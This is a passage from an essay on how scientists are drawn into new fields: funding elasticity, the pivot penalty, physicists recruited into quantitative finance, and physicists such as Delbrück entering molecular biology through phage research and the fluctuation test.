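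Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He measured how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call by comparing the language of their earlier abstracts with that of the call, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. If larger sums attract applicants whose work is further from the call, one can calculate how much extra money makes up for a given distance. Myers also allowed for competition, since a scientist who expects many strong rivals has less reason to apply.

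Myers estimated in a working paper that moving a scientist by one standard deviation costs an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). He described a move of this size as "a qualitatively small difference", yet it required four times the usual funds. In the abstract of the published version, he says only that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money, so the dollar figure is best treated as a rough guide.

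However, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that the topic-specific ones might more than repay their extra cost because the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

His estimates come from scientists who could apply for other NIH grants and continue their existing work. A researcher whose contract is about to end may need much less persuasion. But almost everyone in the data was choosing between topics within biomedicine, and the grants funded research on a topic without requiring anyone to stay with it. Persuading a biologist to leave biology for good could cost far more. Recruiting people who already work on problems close to the host field's will often be cheaper than paying people to move from more distant fields.

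### Outsiders who enter after a leading scientist dies

Newcomers don't always produce low-impact work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to small areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died, and compares them with similar areas whose leading researchers had not died. The study covers 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

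After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the area, while other people published more. A working-paper version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that papers by non-collaborators increased by 8% on average. Many of the additional papers came from scientists new to the area, and an unusually large share became highly cited. These scientists drew on different literature from the existing specialists. Azoulay and colleagues report that the newcomers often applied ideas from outside the area to its mainstream questions.

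Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their power over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so accomplished, since the increase was concentrated in areas that had lost an especially distinguished scientist. Collaborators could still make entry harder after the death. Fewer outsiders came where the remaining researchers formed a close network, or where the dead scientist's allies had influence over funding or publication.

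This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, since newcomers' work received more citations than usual. One reason may be that the areas were small. A cell biologist who takes up a different protein can be an outsider to the specialists on that protein but still cite almost the same journals as before, so the pivot is small. The newcomers also chose when to enter, and those with the most promising ideas may have been the most likely to try. Both explanations fit the data, and a recruiter can use either by looking for people from neighbouring fields who already have an idea for one of the host field's problems.

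Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where experiments are so large that a few teams make up most of the field, or pure mathematics, where teams are often very small. Their results also cover only people who entered and published, so they don't show how many outsiders tried and gave up.

### From an average penalty to a particular recruit

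A low citation count doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers contributed little to the host field. A paper showing that a popular method can't work may save colleagues years of effort yet receive fewer citations than a convenient review. Slow recognition doesn't explain the penalty well, because Hill and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. They also found that patents with larger pivots had a lower market value, judging by how the owners' share prices reacted when the patents were granted. Citations and share prices both miss some kinds of value, and neither was designed to measure what a field most needs. Still, low citation counts harm newcomers even when their work is useful, because hiring committees and funders consider citations. A recruiter who controls posts can reduce that harm by asking specialists to judge the work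 itself.

The penalty also describes only a single unfamiliar paper, not a completed move between fields. The author in the example had a pivot of 0.90 on their first paper in the new field. If they keep citing journals in the new proportions until half of their references from the past three years follow the new pattern and half the old, their next paper of the same kind will have a pivot of only about 0.23. Once the old papers drop out of the three-year window, the pivot will be 0. If the author then writes a celebrated paper, it will count as a success for small pivots, even though it depended on a large one.

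Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using each author's entire earlier career, and the penalty remained. That version doesn't separate a migrant's second paper in a field from their twentieth, which may explain why *Become a better you*, which compared scientists with their own earlier selves, found larger gains in citations after larger changes of direction. Migrants' early papers may have done badly and their later ones well, or the people who did badly may have stopped publishing. Finding out which would require following a group of migrants for ten years or more and keeping those who left in the sample. The early loss matters because it comes when newcomers most need results to get their next post. A two-year fellowship might end before the newcomer has strong results.

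Finally, a programme that selects people carefully could do much better than the 2.2% figure, which describes everyone who wrote a paper with a very large pivot, including people who did so carelessly or only once. It probably can't select people who will avoid the penalty entirely, though, since Hill and colleagues found it at every career stage and among more and less productive scientists alike. If a researcher reached the top 5% with 15% of their papers and moving halved that rate to 7.5%, they would still do better than the average specialist in the host field, but a recruiter who had expected 15% would be disappointed.

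## Attracting people with posts and pay, as finance did with physicists

Banks persuaded physicists to change fields by offering them permanent jobs and high salaries. From the 1980s, enough physicists and mathematicians accepted that a new occupation emerged, the quantitative analyst or "quant", who builds mathematical models for pricing and trading. Many of the physicists had little hope of a permanent post in physics, so pay alone doesn't explain why they moved.

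### The shortage of physics posts

American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1955 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). Employers wanted them at first, but research funding shrank in the late 1960s and the economy turned down. The placement service of the American Institute of Physics recorded the change:

| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants | Applicants per job |
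|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 19.9 |

Experienced physicists suffered too. Europhysics News (1971) describes a survey of people with doctorates and work experience who had used the service in 1970. Close to 40% of the 202 who replied had left physics.

Fewer students then chose physics, and the number of new PhDs fell to about 1,000 a year by the end of the 1970s, according to Optica, the optics society. The number rose again in the 1980s, as did competition for jobs. Kirby and Czujko (1993), in *The Physics Job Market*, estimated that at least 1,150 new physics PhDs entered the American job market in 1992, when there were about 800 openings at universities, national laboratories and companies. Only 1.6% of physicists with PhDs were unemployed, but many had temporary jobs or work unrelated to their training.

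Most of the physicists who left did not go to banks. The share of physics PhDs working outside physics rose from 32% in 1973 to 40% in 1977, before banks recruited many physicists, and had only reached 43% by 1989. Kirby and Czujko mention product development, engineering and computing as alternative work, but not finance. The shortage made physicists available to any employer who could use them, including banks.

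The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, a large particle accelerator under construction in Texas, is a popular explanation for why physicists went to Wall Street. Congress ended the project in October 1993 after it had cost about $2 billion. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) notes that many younger physicists without permanent posts had moved to Texas for it, while several of its senior planners had returned to secure jobs elsewhere. The last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On*.

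Even if all 190 had gone into finance, they would have added little to the number of physicists already looking for work. In 1992, new physics PhDs had outnumbered openings by about 350. The cancellation also hurt physicists elsewhere who had planned to use the machine, and the American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that other areas of physics got no extra money from it. But banks had already been hiring physicists for years, so the cancellation can only have added to an existing movement.

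### Derivatives, computers and pay

Banks needed physicists mostly for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a currency. In 1973 the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened with options on 16 companies' shares. Banks later sold more complicated contracts directly to their clients. The Bank for International Settlements estimated the face value of these privately traded derivatives at about $72 trillion in mid-1998 and more than $600 trillion ten years later. The money at risk was much smaller, because face value is only the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. A bank had to price each contract before selling it and manage the risk afterwards, and computers had become cheap enough to do the calculations during a trading day.

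Pay in finance rose as well. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares American finance with the rest of the nonfarm private sector from 1909 to 2006. Finance workers were unusually educated and well paid until the 1930s, were no longer so by 1980, and then became so again. They earned no more than similarly educated workers elsewhere until 1990, but about 50% more by 2006.

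The comparison with engineers is more relevant to physicists. Among people with postgraduate degrees, financiers and engineers earned about the same until 1980, but by the early 2000s financiers earned over 30% more, according to the summary in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street* (Shu, 2016).

Philippon and Reshef attribute much of the change to deregulation, including the gradual removal of rules that separated ordinary banking from trading in securities. Computers seem to have mattered less. Finance began investing more heavily in them in the 1960s, but its relative pay and education did not rise until after 1980. To check whether finance had simply hired more capable people, Philippon and Reshef also looked at individuals whom a survey had interviewed in two successive years. After they corrected for people the survey had assigned to the wrong industry,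 the rise in the premium was almost as large as before. They could explain about half of the premium as compensation for risk, since finance workers had become more likely to lose their jobs and their earnings varied more.

Their data cover everyone in finance, including bank tellers, so they can't show how much of the pay rise went to physicists or how many physicists it attracted. For a physicist on a third temporary contract, even an ordinary private-sector salary would have been a large improvement.

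### Why a physicist could price an option

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and a bank sells an option to buy it tomorrow for $100. The option will be worth $10 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. If the bank also buys half a share for $50, it will have $45 whether the share rises ($55 − $10) or falls ($45 − $0), so it bears no risk. Ignoring interest, the option must cost $5, the difference between the $50 the bank spent on the half share and the $45 it is sure to have. At any other price, someone could make a certain profit.

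Nobody needed to know how likely the share was to rise. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a version of this argument for a share whose price moves continuously, and Robert Merton developed it further. The seller keeps adjusting the number of shares held, so that gains on the shares always offset losses on the option. The option's value then has to satisfy the Black–Scholes equation:

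∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

Here V is the option's value, S is the share price and t is time. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share's returns fluctuate, and r is the interest rate on a riskless loan. The first term is the change in the option's value as time passes, and the second is the effect of the share's random movements. The last two account for interest on the money tied up in the option and the shares.

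Three steps turn this into an equation from a physics course. Let K be the fixed purchase price and T the option's expiry date.

1. Replace the share price with its logarithm, x = ln(S/K). Random movements are proportional to the share price, so on this scale they have the same size everywhere, and S² disappears from the equation.
2. Measure time backwards from expiry, τ = ½σ²(T − t), and write V = Kv. With k = 2r/σ², the equation becomes ∂v/∂τ = ∂²v/∂x² + (k − 1) ∂v/∂x − kv.
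3. Write v = e^(αx + βτ) u, with α = −(k − 1)/2 and β = −(k + 1)²/4. These values cancel the last two terms.

What remains is the heat equation:

∂u/∂τ = ∂²u/∂x²

The heat equation describes how heat spreads along a rod, with u as the temperature at position x and time τ. The option's value at expiry, which is known in advance for each possible share price, corresponds to the rod's starting temperature. To find today's price, one calculates how the heat has spread by the τ that corresponds to today.

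Physicists had solved this equation in the nineteenth century and had methods for the harder versions that complicated contracts produce. When no formula existed, they could simulate thousands of random price paths and average the results, a technique that physicists had developed for nuclear weapons. They also routinely wrote their own programs and judged which effects were small enough to ignore.

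Still, people don't always recognise a problem they have seen before. Black had a degree in physics and a doctorate in applied mathematics, but he later recalled that he hadn't recognised his own equation as a form of the heat equation. The physicists who arrived in the 1980s had an easier start because Black, Scholes and Merton had already stated the problem in mathematics that physicists knew.

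The likeness to physics also has limits. The equation treats volatility as a constant, like the conductivity of a metal, but traders' use of the equation can change option prices, while a theory about a metal doesn't change its conductivity. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a history of financial models, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how option prices in Chicago moved closer to the equation's predictions as traders began to use it. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the predictions again because people would pay more for protection against another crash.

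### How banks received and trained the newcomers

Emanuel Derman's memoir *My Life as a Quant* (2004) recounts one of these moves. Derman earned a doctorate in particle physics at Columbia University in 1973, then held a series of academic posts in different cities. In 1980 he left for Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and in 1985 he joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He knew little about finance and learned option theory on the job. Early on, he was asked to improve a program that the bank's bond traders used, and he found that they cared as much about its convenience as about the theory behind it. He soon worked with Black, who had also joined Goldman, and Bill Toy on an interest-rate model that other banks adopted.

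Derman had an expert colleague in the host field, users nearby and a salary that didn't depend on publishing, all of which many migrants lack. However, he had little status. Traders earned the profits and the prestige, and quants learned not to discuss mathematics or programming in front of them. MacKenzie found similar attitudes on the Chicago exchange in the 1970s, where some traders mocked colleagues who relied on printed sheets of theoretical prices. The sheets spread anyway because they helped people make money. Unlike the econophysicists who stayed in universities, quants didn't have to win over a profession before anyone would use their work.

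Universities then began to teach the job directly. Carnegie Mellon started a master's degree in computational finance in 1994, Chicago one in financial mathematics in 1996 and Berkeley one in financial engineering in 2001. Derman later directed Columbia's programme. Kirby and Czujko had asked in 1993 whether physicists who did well outside physics might have succeeded sooner without "the detour for a PhD", and the new degrees offered a route into finance without one. Banks and trading firms still hire physicists and mathematicians, but those recruits now compete with people who trained for finance from the start.

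### Which scientists the money attracted

Governments and economists have worried that finance takes the best scientists. To test this, Shu studied people who earned bachelor's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1994 and 2012. She matched graduates to patent records. For the classes of 2006 to 2008, who graduated just before the financial crisis, when finance was hiring heavily, she also used surveys of what they did next.

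Science and engineering students with grades one standard deviation above the average, which usually means ahead of about five in six classmates, went on to produce about 40% more patents than average students. But they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to start in finance, compared with an average of 8.8%. The result was similar for quantitative finance jobs, such as trading, and for other finance jobs.

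Shu also traced 462 high scorers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The five winners each year were less likely than the other high scorers to have ever worked in finance, even as interns. This may be because finance has less use for deep specialist knowledge or because the strongest students prefer research, but Shu's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

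However, finance did not attract weaker students than technology and engineering companies did. The best students mostly went to graduate school. Shu's tests end too early to show which of them left science after a doctorate, as Derman did. Only 1.4% of the physics graduates took a first job in finance, but 9.5% were working there several years later. So the study is better evidence about new graduates than about the typical physicist on Wall Street.

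Finance attracted fewer graduates when its jobs disappeared. The share of MIT's science and engineering graduates who started in finance fell from 8.8% to 5.3% in 2009. At Harvard, fewer than 10% of all graduates chose finance in 2012, according to The Harvard Crimson (2013). Shu found that MIT students who were in their first year during the crisis became about three percentage points more likely to choose science or engineering over economics or management. Those who switched had below-average academic records, and students in their second or third year showed no measurable response. Money seems to have influenced people most when they had not yet specialised, and least when they were most committed to a subject.

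### Two failures and who was to blame

Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund whose partners included Merton and Scholes, looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper bond, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. Because the gaps were tiny, the fund borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own, so a fall of about 4% in the value of its holdings would have wiped out its capital. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, frightened investors rushed to the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. The fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion.

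The second failure concerned pools of loans that banks divided into slices. Investors in the safest slice lost money only if so many borrowers defaulted that the other slices were wiped out, so its value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% chance of default. If their defaults are unrelated, the probability that both default is 0.25%. If they always default together, it is 5%, twenty times as high. In 2000 David Li, who had trained in actuarial science and statistics, proposed linking the separate probabilities with a formula called the Gaussian copula. It represents each borrower's fortunes by a variable that follows a bell curve, and links these variables through correlations. Traders often used a single correlation for a whole pool. When house prices fell across the United States after 2006, mortgage defaults came in clusters,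 and slices that rating agencies had judged almost riskless lost much of their value.

Critics of the models point out that both failures involved treating a market pattern as a law of nature. Past data suggested that the fund's many trades were unlikely to lose money together, and that house prices would not fall everywhere at once. A bell curve with a modest correlation also makes mass defaults look extremely rare, and a precise estimate can discourage people from asking how it was obtained.

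Others blame the way people used the models. The banks that took over Long-Term Capital's trades got their money back by early 2000, which suggests that the fund had judged many of the prices correctly but had borrowed too much to survive until prices recovered. MacKenzie argues that its partners did not trust their models blindly. Other firms had copied their trades, and when those firms sold, apparently unrelated investments fell together. Li himself warned in 2005 that few people understood the essentials of the copula. For *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears interviewed quants who had disliked it for years. Banks kept it because it gave traders a common way to quote prices and let the banks record the expected profit on a deal immediately. Banks also paid the agencies that rated their products.

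Incentives seem to me the wrong place to stop, but they explain more of the damage.

The same trades with far less debt would probably have survived 1998, and bankers who earned bonuses from the copula had little reason to adopt a more cautious formula when their own quants proposed one. The models still mattered, because banks could not have sold such complicated products on such a scale without an accepted formula. Neither failure was simply the work of physicists who misunderstood markets, since Merton and Scholes were economists and Li came from insurance mathematics.

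### What profit can and cannot direct researchers towards

Profit was a good guide for quants when mistakes soon cost money. A trader who hedges an option badly can lose money within days, and will tell whoever built the model. After the 1987 crash exposed the flaw in assuming constant volatility, quants had the data and the motive to correct it. In 1994 Derman and Iraj Kani, another former physicist at Goldman, published a model that let volatility vary with the share price and time, so that the model matched the option prices traders were paying.

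Profits and losses are a much poorer guide when losses are rare. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year by insuring clients against a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the bank $30 million. On average the bank loses $500,000 a year, yet it has a 77% chance of five profitable years in a row. By then it may have promoted the person who designed the contract and dismissed the one who objected. If the bank also values the contract with its own model, as banks did with the copula, an error in the model can show up as profit.

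Profit also excludes losses that fall on other people and the value of useful work that nobody will buy. Philippon and Reshef were careful not to claim that the high pay in finance reflected its value to society. An employer that wants researchers to prevent rare disasters therefore can't rely on rewarding visible results. It has to pay people to look for faults before anything goes wrong, and keep paying them through years without a disaster.

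## Choosing a first problem, as physicists did in molecular biology

Posts and pay can bring researchers into a field, but they still need something useful to work on. Quants had an easy time finding it because banks already had contracts to price. The physicists who moved into biology in the 1930s and 1940s had to find their own problems in a subject where specialists had a decades-long head start. Max Delbrück, the best known of them, tried fruit flies first and gave up. He then turned to bacterial viruses, called bacteriophages or phages, and the phage group formed around him. The group worked in molecular biology, which explains life through the structure of large molecules such as DNA and proteins.

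### From Bohr's lecture to a jar of sewage

In his 1932 lecture "Light and Life", Niels Bohr, one of the creators of quantum theory, suggested that biologists might have to accept life as a basic fact. Physicists had accepted the quantum in the same way, because classical mechanics could not explain why atoms are stable. Bohr never turned the idea into a research programme, according to *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, but it made Delbrück, then a young theoretical physicist, want to study biology. McKaughan (2005), in *The influence of Niels Bohr on Max Delbrück*, warns that people still misunderstand what Delbrück took from Bohr.

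Delbrück started with a side project while he was working in Berlin as an adviser to Lise Meitner, who studied radioactivity. In *How It Was*, an oral history, he recalled that he held private seminars with physicists whom the Nazis had pushed out of their institutes, and soon invited biologists. One of them, Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, was measuring how often radiation causes mutations in fruit flies. In 1935 the two men and Karl Zimmer, who measured the radiation doses, published a paper arguing that genes are large, stable molecules.

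Delbrück's prospects in Germany were poor. Anyone who wanted to lecture at a university had to attend a political camp, and he went to two without satisfying the organisers. But he was interested in biology before he met this obstacle, as Wundt was in psychology before he met his. In 1937 an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity that had supported Delbrück before, offered him a fellowship in London. Delbrück asked to go to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) instead, because it was a centre of fruit-fly genetics. The foundation agreed, provided his employers in Berlin kept his job open.

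At Caltech a leading geneticist suggested a problem on fruit flies to Delbrück and gave him some papers to read. Delbrück couldn't follow them, and found that the terminology alone would take weeks to learn. After missing a seminar on phage, he asked the speaker, Emory Ellis, what it had been about. Ellis had started with no knowledge of microbiology and had isolated a phage from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. Delbrück asked to join him and stopped working on fruit flies.

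### A virus that a physicist could count

Phage particles are too small to see in an ordinary microscope, but they are easy to count. The experimenter spreads a diluted sample over a dense layer of bacteria and leaves it overnight. Each particle multiplies and kills the bacteria around it, leaving a hole about a millimetre wide, called a plaque. If a tenth of a millilitre of a sample diluted a million times produces 50 plaques, the original liquid held 50 × 10 × 1,000,000, or 500 million, particles per millilitre.

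Ellis needed only an autoclave, a sterilising oven, some agar and a few dozen pipettes and dishes. The experiments were also fast. One particle infecting a bacterium produces about 200 more in half an hour, whereas a new generation of fruit flies takes more than a week. So Delbrück could test an idea one day and have an answer the next, much as Abbott later could with Marder.

Newcomers to phage research also had few experts to catch up with. Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor who had fled Europe, met Delbrück at the end of 1940 and later remarked that they were probably the only two people then studying phage for what it could reveal about molecular biology. Others had worked on phage for decades, but the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) quotes a colleague who remembered conflicting reports and "groundless speculations".

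Part of the confusion arose because most researchers isolated their own phages and bacteria. If two laboratories got different results, one might have made a mistake, or their phages might have been different. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. This made phage a model system, a simple organism or object that a community agrees to study so that its members can compare results. A newcomer could now repeat a published experiment, and from 1945 could learn the methods on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor.

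The treaty also had a drawback. The seven phages kill the bacteria they infect, so researchers couldn't use them to study phages that can lie dormant in a bacterium for generations. Around 1950, André Lwoff, a microbiologist in Paris working with a different bacterium, showed how dormant phages survive and become active again.

### The fluctuation test

The group's most famous early result concerned how bacteria become resistant to phage. If a researcher adds phage to a billion bacteria, nearly all of them die, but a few survive and have resistant descendants. The survivors might have mutated before the phage was added, or each bacterium might have had the same tiny chance of surviving an attack, and surviving made it and its descendants resistant. Researchers could find resistant bacteria only by adding phage, so they couldn't look for them beforehand.

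Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, but the numbers varied wildly from day to day. In February 1943, at a faculty dance, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realized he could answer the question with the variation he had been trying to remove.

Suppose a researcher grows eight cultures to the same size, each from a few sensitive bacteria, then adds phage and counts the survivors. If exposure causes resistance, each of the *N* bacteria in a culture has the same small chance *p* of becoming resistant, independently of the others. The mean number of survivors is *Np*, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is *Np*(1 − *p*). Because *p* is tiny, the two are almost equal.

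If mutations happen earlier, the mutants have time to multiply. A bacterium that becomes resistant three divisions before the phage arrives leaves 2³ = 8 resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the very end counts only once. The survivors therefore come in families. These invented counts have the same total, 16, but very different variances:

| What happened | Survivors in the eight cultures | Mean | Variance |
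|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure caused resistance | 1, 4, 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Five mutations at different times before exposure | 0, 1, 0, 8, 2, 0, 1, 4 | 2 | 6.75 |
| One mutation, four divisions before exposure | 0, 0, 16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 28 |

In the second row, the distances from the mean are −2, −1, −2, 6, 0, −2, −1 and 2. Their squares add up to 54, and 54 divided by 8 is 6.75. The culture with eight survivors accounts for 36 of the 54.

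This holds beyond the example. Mutations are rare and independent, so the number that happen at a given stage has a variance equal to its mean, μ. If each of those mutants leaves eight descendants, the number of resistant bacteria has a mean of 8μ but a variance of 64μ, because multiplying a quantity by eight multiplies its variance by 8². One generation earlier, half as many bacteria could mutate, but each mutant would leave twice as many descendants. Early mutations therefore add as much to the long-run average as late ones, but in rare, large jackpots.

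For *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria did the experiments and Delbrück the mathematics. To check their counting method, they first took ten samples from a single culture. Each had between 44 and 65 resistant colonies, with a mean of 51.4 and a variance of 27, which is within the range of chance for so few samples. Ten separate cultures gave between 10 and 183 colonies, with a mean of about 62 and a variance of about 3,500. Many of the resistant bacteria had evidently descended from the same mutants, so the mutations had happened before exposure to the virus.

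The test also allowed Luria and Delbrück to estimate how often mutations happened, even though they could not observe them. In one experiment, 29 of 87 cultures contained no resistant bacteria. If the average number of mutations per culture is *m*, the chance of none is e^(−*m*). Setting this equal to 29/87, or one-third, gives *m* ≈ 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so there had been roughly one mutation for every 220 million bacteria added.

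The counts usually varied even more than the theory predicted, perhaps because the mutation rate changes as a culture grows. The result also does not cover every kind of resistance. Much later, biologists discovered CRISPR, a system with which some bacteria acquire immunity to phage and pass it on to their descendants. Explore Biology describes this as a case of Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired traits.

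The idea for the fluctuation test came from Luria, who had trained as a doctor, though the test is often given as an example of what physicists brought to biology. Delbrück, the physicist, worked out what the idea implied within two weeks. He could do that without knowing much about bacteria because the problem required only a few facts about how they divide.

### Patronage, a popular book and the bomb

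Delbrück could not have done this work without money from people who expected physical methods to change biology. In 1938 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, became the first to use the term "molecular biology" for a broad research programme. According to Olby's *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990), Weaver put new instruments and cooperation between disciplines at its centre. When the outbreak of war left Delbrück unable to return to Berlin, he lived for several months on borrowed money. The foundation then told him about a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University. The foundation paid half his salary of $2,500 a year on condition that he had half his time for research, and it also helped pay for the fluctuation test.

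Many accounts give more credit to *What Is Life?*, a short 1944 book by Erwin Schrödinger, another founder of quantum mechanics. It argued that genes carry a "code-script" in a solid whose structure doesn't simply repeat. Schrödinger built a central chapter on the 1935 paper, to Delbrück's surprise. The physicists Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins and the biologist James Watson were among those who later said the book had influenced them.

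Some of that credit may be hindsight. Olby reports Edward Yoxen's argument that early readers took the book to be mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that the passage on the code-script was brief. It seems more important now because everyone knows there is a genetic code. According to *Deep Reads*, Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of haemoglobin, complained that what was true in the book was not original. The book came too late to explain Delbrück's move or the fluctuation test. It may have mattered most as publicity. *Biophysics* describes many of its readers as physicists and physical chemists weary of war work and looking for something new. Delbrück thought it had publicised the problems of genetics more than phage.

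The atomic bomb gave physicists another reason to move into biology. Many nuclear physicists were uneasy about what their work had made possible, according to Carnegie Science, and biology offered a peaceful use for their techniques. Nuclear programmes also had a great deal of money after the war, and some of it went to biology. Kraft's *Atomic Medicine* describes the growth of biological research in Britain and the United States as a by-product of spending on nuclear weapons.

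### The biophysics bubble

Most of the physicists who entered biology after 1945 are not famous. Rasmussen called the American boom a bubble and linked it to Hiroshima. Enthusiasm and money can bring many people into a field at once, but they don't give each of them a good problem to work on.

The biophysics section at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism shows how a group of physicists could find a first problem in biology. Philip Abelson and his colleagues had an accelerator for making radioactive isotopes, but at first they had no definite biological question. In the summer of 1947, one of them took the phage course, while Abelson went to a marine laboratory to see how biologists worked. They then chose *E. coli* and set out to learn how it makes its own substance from simple chemicals.

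They fed the bacteria nutrients containing radioactive atoms, let them divide several times, broke them up and separated the molecules on paper. Photographic film then showed which molecules had taken up the radioactive atoms. The group used this method to trace how the bacterium makes 15 of its 19 amino acids (the units of proteins). The group's 1955 book on the work became a standard reference. By then the physicists had also recruited a biologist. The section published about 200 papers before the institution closed it in the 1970s, when many other laboratories were doing similar work.

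The group took about five years to settle on a research focus, which an institution with its own money could allow. Few popular histories of molecular biology mention this delay, but it was hardly a failure. Olby concludes that only physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence on the new field. Immersion probably helped, but early success may also have led to immersion, since people whose first experiments in biology go well have more reason to stay and learn.

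### What the physicists contributed

The phage group's own histories of molecular biology made physicists the heroes. Olby's list of founders suggests their backgrounds were more mixed. Of the eleven people he names, only three, Crick, Delbrück and Wilkins, trained solely as physicists. William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin and Linus Pauling trained in both physics and chemistry, and Perutz in chemistry. Luria came from medicine, and Watson, François Jacob and Jacques Monod from biology.

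The structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick published in 1953, depended on several disciplines:

- **Bacteriology.** In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA could carry a heritable trait from dead bacteria to living ones. Most scientists had expected genes to be made of protein.
- **Biochemistry.** Many chemists believed that DNA contained its four bases (the units that differ along the chain) in equal amounts and a repeating order, which would have left it little room to carry information. In 1949 Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions differed between species.
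- **Crystallography.** X-ray photographs taken by Franklin and by Wilkins's group showed the dimensions of the molecule and suggested a helix.

Crystallography came partly from physics, and Olby considers its X-ray methods the most important contribution physics made to molecular biology. But crystallography was a technique, and chemists such as Perutz used it too. The phage group also borrowed some of its methods from bacteriologists, who had been diluting samples and counting plaques before Delbrück arrived.

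The historian Evelyn Fox Keller argued in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* (1990) that biologists could borrow authority from physics, as well as techniques, by adopting its language and attitudes and by associating themselves with famous physicists. This would help explain why histories of molecular biology give so much space to Bohr and Schrödinger, neither of whom did an experiment in the field. *Molecular Biology*, a review of the field's origins, quotes a similar suspicion that molecular biologists gave their new science prestigious founders.

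Pnina Abir-Am, a critic of the founders' histories, went further. According to Olby, she described the relationship as imperialism, in which physicists used their instruments to conquer a lower-status field, while the real successes came from biological thinking. Olby accepts that status mattered but is not convinced that the newcomers lacked biological ideas. The phage group's work supports his view, because its main questions came from genetics and its experiments needed hardly any instruments.

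Delbrück's reputation as a physicist probably made it easier for him to get a fellowship and a hearing, but he also made real contributions, and his reputation can't explain why ten cultures varied as the theory predicted. He and his colleagues mostly added a way of working, in which they agreed on a simple system and designed experiments whose possible results they had calculated beforehand. This approach was less useful for discovering what genes were made of. Delbrück knew of Avery's result early, because Avery's brother worked at Vanderbilt and showed him a letter about it. Yet in *A Physicist Looks at Biology*, Delbrück (1949) doubted that following radioactive atoms into new phage particles could reveal how phage copies itself. Three years later Alfred Hershey, a member of his group, and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to show that a phage injects its DNA into the bacterium and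 leaves most of its protein outside.

### The biochemists' objections

Biochemists had studied the chemistry of living things long before the physicists arrived, and some resented the newcomers' fame. One described molecular biologists as "biochemists practising without a licence". The quarrel became public in Britain in 1968, when a working group under John Kendrew asked for more money for molecular biology and for changes in how universities taught biology. Some members of the Biochemical Society were outraged. In its official reply, the Society welcomed the money and the teaching reforms but insisted that molecular biology was part of biochemistry.

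The two groups also disagreed about science. In the early 1950s, most biochemists who studied how cells make proteins thought that sets of enzymes joined the amino acids in the right order. The rival theory was that genes served as templates. The biochemists Peter Campbell and Thomas Work rejected it in 1953, partly because they saw the gene as an abstract idea and thought it might be a mistake to identify it with any chemical.

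The biochemists were wrong about that, but their experience was still valuable. Watson and Crick had questioned whether DNA needed enzymes to copy itself. According to Olby, no biochemist would have taken the suggestion seriously, and cells do need enzymes to copy DNA. In the modern account, cells also use both a template and enzymes to make proteins. Two of the people who did most to establish that account, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, had begun by studying the enzymes. A newcomer who had dismissed the biochemists as old-fashioned would have missed the role of enzymes.

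### The laws Delbrück hoped for

In 1949 Delbrück still hoped that close study of living cells would produce a paradox, as the study of atoms had, and that resolving it would require new laws. He had not entered biology to find the chemical structure of the gene. He thought quantum mechanics might not be able to explain even replication. He also admitted that phage was less simple than he had hoped, since two phages infecting the same bacterium could exchange genes.

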